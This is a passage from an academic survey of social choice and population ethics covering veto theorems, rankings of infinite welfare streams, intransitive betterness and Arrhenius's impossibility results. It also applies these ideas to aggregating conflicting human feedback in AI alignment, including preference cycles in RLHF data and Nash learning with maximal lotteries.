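The last column of the table suggests a less drastic response to disagreement. Duddy and Piggins use Broome's term "hard" for the gaps left by the unanimity rule, and propose a "soft" alternative in which "A is socially preferred to B" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Under their proportional rule, this degree is the share of people who prefer A. A vote of 999 to 1 gives 0.999, so the dissenter can keep the degree below 1 but cannot force it to 0.

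Whether such a weak veto is possible depends on what transitivity requires of degrees. Duddy and Piggins prove that each oligarch again has a full veto if positive degrees for A over B and B over C must produce a positive degree for A over C. The proportional rule needs a looser standard. If a share p of people prefer A to B and a share q prefer B to C, the share who prefer A to C is at least p + q − 1. In Condorcet's profile, p and q are both 2/3, so at least 1/3 must prefer A to C, and exactly 1/3 do. If p and q are both 1/2, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

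Recording the share of voters who prefer A to B describes disagreement better than leaving the pair unranked, but a system that has to act on these shares must still choose between completeness and transitivity. If it ranks A above B whenever the share exceeds a fixed threshold, it is using an ordinary voting rule that satisfies independence. A threshold of one-half allows Condorcet's cycle, a threshold of (m − 1)/m prevents cycles among m options, and only unanimity guarantees transitivity.

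### Relaxing independence as well

All these results assume independence. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, calls the liberum veto oligarchy "vastly unsatisfactory" and attributes Arrow's result mainly to independence, combined with the requirement that a single social ranking determine the choice from every set of available options. Holliday and Kelley relax both independence and the ordering condition, and obtain rules with neither dictators nor vetoes.

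They argue against independence by comparing Condorcet's profile with one in which the three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, B, C. In both profiles, voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voter 2 prefers B to A. In the new profile, everyone ranks C last, and there is no obstacle to ranking A above B. In Condorcet's profile, any reason to rank A above B is equally a reason to rank B above C and C above A. Independence nevertheless requires the same social comparison of A and B in both profiles.

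Holliday and Kelley therefore split each comparison into two parts. The advantage of A over B depends only on how people rank A against B, and could be the margin of votes. The standard that this advantage has to exceed depends on everything else in the profile. Society ranks A above B if

Advantage(A, B) > Standard(A, B),

where the advantage of B over A is the negative of the advantage of A over B, and the standard is never below zero. A rule that satisfies independence can use a standard of zero in every profile. If the standard may vary, a change in people's views about C can turn a ranking of A above B into a gap or a tie, but it can never reverse it.

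Covering, which dates from work by Donald Gillies in 1959, is one rule that fits this model. A covers B if A beats B by majority vote and every option that beats A also beats B. In Condorcet's profile, C beats A but not B, so A does not cover B, and by symmetry every pair is unranked. Covering can still rank some pairs inside a cycle. In Holliday and Kelley's example with four options, A beats B and C, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A and B. Only D beats A, and D also beats B, so A covers B even though both belong to a majority cycle.

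Covering is transitive and satisfies Pareto and anonymity. If 999 of 1,000 voters prefer A to B, covering ranks A above B unless some third option ties with B and beats A by the narrowest possible margin, 501 to 499.

This result depends on allowing gaps in the ranking. Holliday and Kelley prove that, with at least four options, a transitive rule that satisfies Pareto and lets verdicts weaken only into ties must again have a group of people with vetoes. Relaxing independence alone does not remove vetoes either. Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that a complete and transitive social ranking of at least four options still gives someone a veto, even if independence only forbids outright reversals.

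Arrow defended completeness by arguing that society cannot abstain, because some outcome will prevail. Holliday and Kelley answer that choosing requires only an option that no other option beats. They also warn against later treating every unranked pair as a tie. This can destroy transitivity, and it loses information that may matter later, since an unranked pair might call for more deliberation and a tie for a coin toss.

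Split Cycle, another of their examples, gives up transitivity to rank more pairs. In each majority cycle, it discards every majority with the smallest margin, and it keeps the rest. Suppose A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. Split Cycle discards the last result and ranks A above B and B above C. It does not rank A above C, because a majority prefers C. Adding that ranking to restore transitivity would break even the weakened form of independence. To see why, suppose two voters change their rankings from B, C, A to C, B, A. C still beats A by 1 vote, because both voters already preferred C to A. But C now also beats B by 1, so there is no cycle and C ranks above A. If A had ranked above C before, the order of A and C would have reversed although nobody had changed their mind about those two.

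A drawback of these rules is that whether society ranks A above B can depend on what people think of C, so the choice of which options to put on the ballot matters more. Choices from different sets can also look inconsistent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A and C tie. If only B and C are available, neither covers the other, because A beats B but not C, so both remain eligible. Once A is available, B drops out and C stays in, although a majority prefers B to C.

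Covering also violates positive involvement, which requires that an extra voter who ranks an option first should never turn it from a winner into a loser. Split Cycle satisfies positive involvement but, unlike Covering, fails path independence, which requires that dividing the options into smaller sets and choosing in stages should not affect the final choice. A designer who wants a rule without vetoes therefore has to choose which of these faults to accept.

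### Conflicting human feedback

In 1991, Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman applied Arrow's theorem to commonsense reasoning in AI, as Endriss and Grandi recount. One default rule might suggest that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another that he was not because he was a Republican. Doyle and Wellman wanted to explain why attempts to merge many such patterns of inference into one universal logic had failed. They allowed gaps in the rankings, but required the merged ranking to compare any two states of belief that at least one pattern compared. Under Arrow's other conditions, one pattern must then dictate the result.

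The same problem arises when people disagree about how an AI system should behave. In 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory to deal with conflicting human feedback. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, agree that training on human feedback already combines people's preferences, often without acknowledgement. But they deny that this lets developers avoid moral theory, because someone still has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and which rule to use to combine them.

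Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a content moderation system that must either censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph or leave it up. The photograph documents the horrors of war, but it also shows a naked child, who is now a woman and still alive. If 999 of 1,000 people consulted wanted to leave it up, majority voting would leave it up, while the unanimity rule would rank neither option above the other. The votes cannot settle which rule to use, which supports their point.

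Majority voting cannot produce cycles when there are only two options. But a language model chooses among far more possible answers than there are people to compare them, so the veto theorems apply in full. A developer who requires independence and equal treatment of all answers must then accept either cycles or a veto for someone. Covering and Split Cycle avoid both, but they require data on how people compare each answer with many others, and a typical annotator sees only two at a time.

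## Pareto and anonymity in infinite futures

With finitely many people, a designer can choose from many complete rankings that satisfy Pareto and anonymity, including ranking by total welfare. The contradictions in population ethics and voting theory came from adding further principles. If the future never ends, Pareto and anonymity cause problems even without those principles, because totals are often infinite and rearranging welfare can make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

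Economists usually describe such a future as a stream, an endless list of welfare levels (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) with one entry per generation. The examples here treat each generation as one person. Philosophers more often discuss infinite worlds, where people need not come in any order. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, gives reasons from cosmology to take such worlds seriously. Measurements are consistent with a universe with no curvature, which could be infinite, and the theory of eternal inflation implies infinitely many regions where life could arise. She adds that many of the resulting problems affect even people who think an infinite population is extremely unlikely.

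### Finite and full anonymity

Under finite anonymity, a stream stays equally good when finitely many people swap welfare levels. Full anonymity extends this to any rearrangement, including those that involve infinitely many people.

Full anonymity contradicts Pareto. Suppose there is one person for every integer, and everyone above zero has welfare 1 while everyone else has 0. If each person instead gets the welfare of the next person up, person zero rises from 0 to 1 and no one else's welfare changes. Pareto therefore ranks the new outcome higher, but full anonymity ranks the two equally because the same welfare levels have only been reassigned among the same people.

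| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| After | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Person 0 gains and nobody loses, so the new outcome is better under Pareto. But the shift only rearranges welfare, so under full anonymity the two outcomes are equally good. This can't happen with finitely many people, because a rearrangement that raises one person's welfare has to lower someone else's.

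Allowing gaps in the ranking does not help, because both principles require this pair to be ranked and they require different rankings. A designer who keeps Pareto has to weaken anonymity, usually to finite anonymity.

### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete, transitive ranking of streams satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity. Zame sketches the proof in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007). The proof starts from a partial order that ranks x above y if some finite rearrangement of x is better than y under Pareto. Edward Szpilrajn's extension theorem of 1930 then guarantees a completion, which is a complete ranking that keeps every comparison in the partial order.

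In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function represents such a ranking. Two welfare levels are enough to show why:

1. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as r₁, r₂, r₃, …. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let A(p) be the stream in which person n has welfare 1 if rₙ is below p, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let B(p) be the same stream with one more person raised from 0 to 1. By Pareto, B(p) is better than A(p), so a function u that represented the ranking would leave an interval between u(A(p)) and u(B(p)).
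3. If q is greater than p, infinitely many people are at 1 in A(q) but not in A(p). After at most one swap, the extra person in B(p) is one of them, so A(q) is better than B(p). The interval for q therefore lies entirely above the interval for p.
4. Every interval contains a rational number, and no two intervals share one. But there are more real numbers p than there are rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

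A designer therefore can't specify such a ranking the way engineers usually specify an objective. Svensson's proof also doesn't give her a description without numbers, such as a list of priorities, because it uses Szpilrajn's theorem, which relies on the axiom of choice. According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each, even if no rule determines the picks. Most mathematics that economists use needs only a weaker axiom, dependent choice, which allows an endless sequence of choices made one after another.

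Zame showed that the weaker axiom is not enough. Coin tosses can illustrate his argument. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person in two streams has welfare 0 or 1, and suppose the event "the first stream is better" has a probability. Swapping finitely many people never affects this event, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law its probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second stream is equally likely to be better, so both probabilities are 0 and the streams are almost certainly equally good. If we turn over one person's coin in the first stream, the new stream is just as random, so it is also almost certainly exactly as good as the second stream, and therefore as the original first stream. But Pareto ranks one of those two above the other. This contradiction shows that the event has no probability.

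Mathematicians call such an event non-measurable. In 1970, Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which dependent choice holds and every set of real numbers is measurable, so no complete ranking in that model satisfies both principles. Zame also proved that, even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a ranking and prove that it satisfies both principles.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar result with a different proof. It needs only two welfare levels and a version of Pareto that counts an improvement as strict only if infinitely many people gain. Lauwers cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared proving that something exists without constructing it to announcing that a treasure exists without disclosing where. Lauwers adds that, in this case, nobody will ever disclose the location.

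Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) prove in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* that a complete ranking can satisfy Pareto and finite anonymity and still rank one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. This refutes another of Zame's claims, that any ranking with finite anonymity must leave almost all pairs tied or unranked. Their ranking also depends on the axiom of choice, so it is no easier to write down.

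### What a programmer has to give up

Any rule a programmer can write is an explicit description, so she has to give up completeness, transitivity, Pareto or finite anonymity. She could discount the future, as engineers commonly do when they train agents over unlimited horizons. This gives a complete ranking but violates finite anonymity. With a discount factor of 0.99, a person's welfare counts half as much as that of someone 69 places earlier. She could instead ignore everyone after some fixed date, but then improving later lives doesn't change the ranking, which violates Pareto.

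A less drastic option is to require Pareto only when nearly everyone gains. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) and *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) show when this helps.

| Who must gain, if nobody loses, for the outcome to be better | When an explicit complete ranking with finite anonymity exists |
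|---|---|
| At least one person | Never, if there are two or more welfare levels |
| A share of the first n people that approaches 100% as n grows | Only if there are finitely many welfare levels |
| All but finitely many people | Only if no subset of the welfare levels is ordered like the integers, with no lowest or highest member |
| Everyone | Under the same condition as for all but finitely many people |

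A whole-number scale from 0 to 100 passes the last three tests, while a continuous scale fails all of them. For whole-number levels from 1 upwards, Dubey and Laguzzi construct a function that satisfies full anonymity. It ranks the stream with fewer people at level 1 higher, then breaks ties by the number at level 2, and so on until some level has infinitely many people. But if infinitely many people are at level 1, everyone else's level does not affect the ranking, so a stream in which everybody is at level 1 ties with one in which every second person is at level one million.

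### Partial orders that can be written down

A designer who wants to keep Pareto in full can accept a ranking that leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Svensson started from such a partial order, the Suppes–Sen ranking, which contains only what Pareto and finite anonymity imply. It ranks (3, 1, 1, 1, …) above (1, 2, 1, 1, …), just as (5, 2) ranked above (1, 4) for Ann and Ben. It does not rank (0, 2, 2, 2, …) against (1, 1, 1, 1, …), because someone remains at 0 however many people swap places. The two streams are therefore unranked even though only one person loses 1 and everybody else gains 1. If welfare levels are random numbers between 0 and 1, the Suppes–Sen ranking almost certainly leaves any two streams unranked.

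The overtaking criterion ranks more pairs by comparing the total welfare of the first n people. One stream is better if its total is higher from some n onwards, and two are equally good if their totals match from some n onwards. Overtaking ranks (0, 2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, 1, …), since its total is 4 against 3 after three people and its lead keeps growing. It leaves these two unranked:

- x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …)
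- y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …)

Stream x is ahead by 1 after any odd number of people, and y is ahead by 1 after any even number. A system with a fixed horizon would rank them according to whether its horizon was odd or even.

Lauwers describes a way to fill such gaps that shows where the axiom of choice comes in. Suppose some sets of numbers count as decisive, and x is at least as good as y if the values of n at which x's total is at least y's form a decisive set. For the ranking to be complete, exactly one of every set and its complement must be decisive, so either the odd numbers or the even numbers are. The overlap of two decisive sets must also be decisive, and no finite set may be. Such a collection is a free ultrafilter. It would produce a complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity, but nobody can describe one explicitly, because it requires choosing between a set and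 its complement infinitely many times, and no rule can settle every choice.

Another drawback of overtaking is that it depends on the order of the people. It ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) above (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …), but the ranking reverses if the same people are renumbered so that two who do better in the second stream come before each one who does better in the first. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, object that this is not truly impartial. Frank Ramsey's original argument was that it should not matter when a person lives, and infinitely many people alive at once would have no natural order.

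They therefore use Permutation Invariance, which requires that rearranging two worlds in the same way never change how they compare. Unlike full anonymity, this is consistent with Pareto. In the example with a person for every integer, the outcomes before and after the shift need not be equally good, but how they compare must stay the same if both are rearranged again in the same way.

### Askell's argument for widespread gaps

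Askell showed that Pareto and this kind of impartiality together rule out completeness. In a short proof by Goodman and Lederman, A and B are two infinite groups with no members in common. World w has everyone in A at 1, world v has everyone in B at 1, and all others are at 0. Exchanging the groups turns each world into the other, so neither can be better. To see that they can't be equally good either, let w⁻ be the same as w except that one member of A drops to 0. Pareto makes w better than w⁻, so if v were as good as w, v would also be better than w⁻ by transitivity. But the people at 1 in w⁻ are also an infinite group with nobody in B, so exchanging that group with B shows that v is not better than w⁻.

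So w and v form a gap. In the population cases, a gap left some principle only uncertainly satisfied, but here both principles hold in full because neither requires ranking w against v.

Askell's own argument covers many more pairs. In the example below, each column stands for infinitely many people.

| World | A₁ | A₂ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| w₂ | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| w₃ | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
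| w₄ | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The pair w₃ and w₄ is a rearrangement of w₁ and w₂. In both pairs, infinitely many people go from 1 to 7, infinitely many from 3 to 4, and infinitely many from 7 to 1. If w₁ were at least as good as w₂, then w₃ would be at least as good as w₄. But by Pareto, w₂ is better than w₃ and w₄ is better than w₁, so w₂ would be better than w₁, which contradicts the assumption. A similar rearrangement, which splits C instead of A, shows that w₂ is not at least as good as w₁.

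The results extend to worlds that contain different people. Suppose two worlds have no one in common, and each has infinitely many people at 1, infinitely many at 100, and nobody below 1 or above 100. Askell's theorem implies that neither is better, even if one has a million people at 100 for every person at 1 and the other has the reverse. This is much harder to accept than the gap between w and v.

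### How much a ranking can still compare

Goodman and Lederman ask how many of these gaps a better ranking could close. Their candidate adds up every person's gain or loss between two worlds, and ranks the worlds only if the sum does not depend on the order of addition. If each world contains only finitely many different welfare levels, this means that w is at least as good as v if only finitely many people are worse off in w and the gains at least make up for their losses. The candidate ranks (0, 2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, 1, …), but it does not rank two worlds when infinitely many people gain 100 and infinitely many others lose 1.

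They prove that, for such worlds, no ranking that satisfies Pareto, Permutation Invariance and one further condition can compare any pair that this ranking leaves uncompared. The further condition requires that if w is at least as good as v, it remains so when each person's welfare in w, and likewise in v, is averaged with their welfare in a third world. An egalitarian could reject this condition, because averaging can remove inequality. If worlds may contain infinitely many welfare levels, a ranking can compare somewhat more pairs. It can rank one world above another when infinitely many people gain 1 and the losses shrink towards zero, as in 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on.

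Other responses reject one of Askell's axioms. One replaces Pareto with a rule that compares total welfare in ever larger regions of space. This would favour the world with a million people at 100 for each person at 1, if people are spread evenly in those proportions. But under this rule, people's locations can matter more than their welfare. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 10 and infinitely many others have −10, spread out so that every region has about two people at 10 for each person at −10. Now raise everyone's welfare by 1, but move people so that every region has about two at −9 for each one at 11. The total for three typical neighbours falls from 10 to −7, so the rule ranks the new world lower although everyone is better off.

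*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) also lets infinite rearrangements change a world's value. It assigns infinite worlds extended numerical values that reflect finite changes, so raising one person's welfare by 1 raises the total by 1.

Another reason to doubt Pareto comes from Parfit, who argued that experiences matter more than whose experiences they are. Askell replies by comparing a world where each person lives for one good day with a world where the same people each live for 100,000 good days. Both worlds contain infinitely many good days, so a view on which only experiences matter may not distinguish them, even though everyone lives far longer in the second.

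One could also deny that rearranged worlds must compare in the same way. The ranking would then depend on which people were in which position, which Askell finds both unfair and arbitrary. A subtler objection is that some rearrangements are impossible, because people could not have existed without some of their traits. She answers that the argument needs the worlds to match only in ethically relevant respects, which would rarely include those traits.

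Marginal Revolution's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), a blog post about her thesis, objects that a gift of ice cream makes someone better off whatever else the cosmos contains. Pareto implies that the gift is an improvement if it affects nobody else. Goodman and Lederman's ranking can also evaluate any act that affects only finitely many people. But many acts also change who is born later, and if the future is endless, those changes may never stop. Infinitely many people might then exist only if the gift is made, and infinitely many others only if it is not. If both groups include infinitely many very good and very bad lives, even giving the ice cream and not giving it could be incomparable.

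## Giving up transitivity instead

A designer who dislikes gaps in the ranking can instead keep every verdict her principles give and let the ranking run in a circle. In the Mere Addition Paradox, Q (ten people at 101 and 990 at 1) is then better than P (ten at 100), R (1,000 at 3) is better than Q, and P is better than R. Dominance Addition, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and Quality all hold. The three verdicts contradict each other only if "better than" is transitive, and some philosophers think it isn't.

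### Spectrum arguments

The best-known arguments against transitivity come from the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin. Temkin published his in 1996, using an example from Rachels that, according to Pummer, appeared in print two years later. *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox* breaks their argument about pain into three claims:

- Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
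- A spectrum of distinguishable experiences leads from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
- Very mild discomfort, however long it lasts, is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

Suppose intensity runs from 100 (torture) down to 1 (a faint itch). A year at 100 is better than ten years at 99, which is better than a hundred years at 98, and so on down to an immensely long itch. Transitivity implies that the year of torture is better than the itch, but the last claim implies that it is worse.

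Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve object that the three claims do not imply a cycle. As in Zeno's paradox, a series of ever smaller reductions in pain (100, 75, 62.5 and so on) might never get below 50. The example avoids this by fixing each reduction at 1, but the first claim then has to hold for a reduction of that size everywhere on the scale, which is a stronger assumption.

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) distinguishes two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, so it is the same in every comparison, and transitivity follows. On the Essentially Comparative View, the relevant factors can change depending on which alternative the outcome is compared with. For instance, in Temkin's case of three possible people, Person 1 is the deciding factor between u and v, while Person 3 is the deciding factor between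 v and w.

In *Sources of transitivity*, Muñoz (2022) argues that transitivity can fail even if values never change in this way, provided that they have several dimensions that do not simply add up. For example, a cycle can arise if the shorter of two pains is better when their intensities differ by 10 or less, and the milder one is better otherwise.

| Pain | Intensity | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 30 | 1 |
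| Moderate | 20 | 10 |
| Dull | 10 | 100 |

The sharp pain is better than the moderate one, the moderate one is better than the dull one, and the dull one is better than the sharp one. Each pain stays the same in every comparison.

Such a cycle conflicts with a modest principle about wholes, that replacing every part with something worse makes the whole worse. Suppose someone will suffer all three pains, and we replace the sharp pain with the moderate one, the moderate one with the dull one, and the dull one with the sharp one. Every replacement is for the worse, yet she still faces the same three pains, and an outcome cannot be worse than itself. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin agrees that "better than" is asymmetric, meaning two things can never each be better than the other. A defender of cycles who accepts asymmetry has to reject the principle about wholes.

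A similar argument works for pleasures. Suppose each pleasure in a chain is slightly weaker than the one before but lasts so much longer that it seems better, although the first seems better than the last. Suppose also that the same pain is added to each, bad enough to outweigh the last pleasure but not the first. The first combination is good and the last is not, so somewhere in the chain a good combination is followed immediately by one that is not good. If the added pain doesn't change how neighbours compare, the one that is not good is better. This violates even the weak premise that a good thing is never worse than one that is not good.

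*The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) accepts that Temkin's examples reveal a real conflict between common beliefs, but keeps transitivity in all of them except a troubling case that involves infinity. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* adds that there are several ways to decide which option in a spectrum is best overall, none of which depends on whether "better than" is transitive. This matters to a designer because the system has to pick something either way.

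### Choosing from a cycle

If P, Q and R form a cycle, each is worse than one of the others, so "choose the best" gives no answer. Many moral theories count an action as wrong unless its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, so they count all three choices as wrong. The cycle doesn't cause this problem if the system can choose a fourth population that is better than all three.

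In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius considers several replies. One is to accept that some situations are moral dilemmas in which every action is wrong, and try to avoid those situations. Arrhenius doubts that such dilemmas exist, because a plausible morality should make it at least logically possible to avoid doing wrong. Another reply is that actions in a cycle are neither right nor wrong. But if there is also a fourth option in which everyone's life is terrible, this view implies that choosing it is neither right nor wrong, when it is clearly wrong.

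The philosopher David Boonin proposes a more promising reply: drop the ranking of outcomes and state directly what one ought to choose. One might hold that Q is permissible when the options are P and Q, that one ought to choose R when the options are Q and R, and that one ought to choose P when the options are P and R or all three. These judgements are consistent unless some principle links choices from different sets of options.

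Gregory Kavka suggested that if X is permissible when the alternative is Y, and Y is permissible when the alternative is Z, then X is permissible when all three are available. Parfit offered a counterexample. A woman may permissibly have a child with a mild disability rather than no child, and may permissibly have no child rather than the same child without the disability. But if all three options are available, it seems wrong to have the child with the disability.

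### Arrhenius's theorem about choice

Arrhenius avoids Kavka's principle by comparing options only within a single choice. He restates the principles as rules about what is wrong when both of the populations in question are available:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, choosing the other is wrong.
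- Non-Anti-Egalitarianism: if choosing a perfectly equal population is wrong, so is choosing an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.
- Dominance Addition: if choosing a population is wrong, so is choosing one that lacks some of its people with positive welfare and in which everyone else is worse off.
- Quality: for at least one excellent population, if choosing it is wrong, so is choosing any population with very low positive welfare.

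He also requires that in every situation at least one action is not wrong, a condition he calls Separate Satisfiability. Suppose the only options are P, Q, R and a fourth population, D, in which 1,000 people have welfare 4.

1. D and R are both perfectly equal and have 1,000 people, and everyone in D is better off. By Egalitarian Dominance, choosing R is wrong.
2. Q is the same size as R but unequal, with an average of 2 instead of 3. Since R is wrong, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism makes Q wrong.
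3. Ten people in Q are better off than anyone in P, and the rest have positive welfare. Since Q is wrong, Dominance Addition makes P wrong.
4. P is excellent, and welfare in D is positive but very low. Since P is wrong, Quality makes D wrong.

Every option is now wrong, which violates Separate Satisfiability. The proof never ranks the populations, so it uses neither the transitivity nor the completeness of "better than". Letting the right choice depend on what else is available does not avoid this violation either, because the options stay the same throughout the proof.

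D starts the chain. Without it, the rules would imply only that if one of P, Q and R is wrong, the others are too, so a theory that permitted all three would satisfy the rules.

Arrhenius also proves a version about value that replaces transitivity with Maximality, the requirement that every set of populations contain at least one that is not worse than any other in the set. If all three original principles hold, the set of P, Q and R violates Maximality. He adds that a designer who doubts Dominance Addition gains little by dropping it, because a similar theorem follows from weaker conditions, including a version of Weak Non-Sadism.

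### What the theorem implies for gaps

If an agent with gaps in its ranking may choose any option that no other option beats, it always has something it may choose from a finite set, because its ranking is acyclic. With a critical band from 0 to 5, D is better than R and Q, and P is unranked against all three, so the agent may choose P or D. Both Maximality and Separate Satisfiability hold.

But the agent still violates one of the restated rules, Dominance Addition, under which choosing P is wrong whenever choosing Q is. The agent is not allowed to choose Q, because D is better, yet it is allowed to choose P. The ranking satisfied the original principle only uncertainly, but the agent's choices violate the restated one outright. If the agent also refused P, it would have to refuse D as well or violate Quality.

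The violation appears only when another available option beats Q. If P and Q are the only options, the agent may choose either, and the rule is satisfied. A defender of gaps can also object to the rule. It requires anything that disqualifies Q to disqualify P too, which is plausible if Q is at least as good as P, but if there is a gap between them, Q is not at least as good as P. Breaking the rule seems less bad than having no permissible option.

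### Cycles in preference data

Developers face a version of the same problem when majorities of annotators form a cycle, which no reward model can represent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties or cycles, some reward function agrees with every majority. With three answers, cycles arise for about 6% of the ways to divide people among the six possible rankings. If at least three people rank n answers at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so cycles are almost certain when there are many answers. Real annotators agree more than this, but a similar bound holds if people favour some answers over others only to a limited degree.

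Cycles can also come from combining several measures of quality. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as votes between pairs of language models tested on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle. This is a lenient test, because the search covered every set of three.

Many developers treat cycles as errors. The method in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. Some evidence from AI judges supports this approach. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports more inconsistency from weaker judges, and generally also when the models being compared are closer in quality. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the share of cyclic judgements about long answers ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

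However, error does not fully explain these inconsistencies. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven language models to choose between jokes, between people in the path of a runaway car, between cities by population and between isotopes by half-life. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. For nearly every model and task, random noise around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies, and a mixture of several transitive rankings often predicted the choices better. Such a mixture has the same form as Eckersley's probability distribution over total orders. But the inconsistencies also appeared for city populations, where a correct ranking exists, so they are not evidence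 that the underlying values are cyclic.

### Lotteries over answers

Instead of repairing cycles, a developer can train a model to respond to them by randomising. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The language model then plays a game against a rival, in which each tries to give the answer that people prefer. The aim is to find the policy π, a probability for each answer, that maximises

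min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from the rival policy π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing policy. No rival can beat it more than half the time.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this solution is a voting rule from the 1960s called a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent pick either answer equally often. In the survey where 90% preferred Q to P, 80% R to Q and 60% P to R, the margins are 80, 60 and 20 points. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so P gets 37.5%, Q 12.5% and R 50%. Against Q, the lottery loses by 80 points when it returns P and wins by 60 when it returns R, and these cancel out because 0.375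 × 80 = 0.5 × 60. A system that maximised the rewards fitted to the same survey would always return R.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained small language models on 2,048 simulated choices that formed a cycle among red, green and blue. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produced a model that always answered green, an arbitrary winner, while the lottery method produced one that gave each colour about a third of the time. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text. Another language model preferred summaries from its best version to those from an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. The researchers caution that the comparison is not quite fair because the two methods learn from different kinds of model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to image generators.

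A preference model can also represent gaps better than rewards can. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, argue that a machine would need data about pairs to learn which options are on a par. Suppose people split evenly between X and Y, and between X+ and Y, but mostly prefer X+ to X. A preference model can store all three figures, but rewards cannot fit them. The equilibrium policy then never returns X and may mix X+ and Y in any proportion, much like an agent that may choose any option that no other option beats.

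Lotteries also do fairly well on average welfare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average that the method achieves. Distortion depends on β, which is higher when people more reliably pick the answer they value more. For large β, Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2, and no method can guarantee less from one comparison per person. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, and can grow exponentially in β if training must keep the model close to its original behaviour.

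### What randomising leaves unsolved

Randomising does not protect minorities when one answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy randomises only if there is no such answer. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% support, so the policy always returns the fourth. Developers generally cannot fix this by changing how the game scores preferences. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no smooth scoring rule can guarantee a policy that matches a chosen distribution of people's preferences.

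Serving different lotteries to different people helps somewhat. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes users' group memberships into account, even when groups overlap. On people's ratings of four coffees, the policy reduced distortion in the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08, where 1 means the group does as well as it would under its best single lottery.

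A lottery also leaves the cycle in place. Whatever answer a user receives, a majority may prefer another, and a system that keeps switching to the preferred answer could cycle forever. With Arrhenius's four populations, if each verdict of the original principles counts as a win by the same margin, the maximal lottery gives P, Q and D a probability of one-third each and never picks R, which does no better than D against any of the others. The designer could treat this lottery as a fifth option, which none of the restated rules covers. But she would then be letting her system pick at random an outcome that would be wrong to choose directly under those rules.

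## How incompleteness conflicts with Pareto under risk

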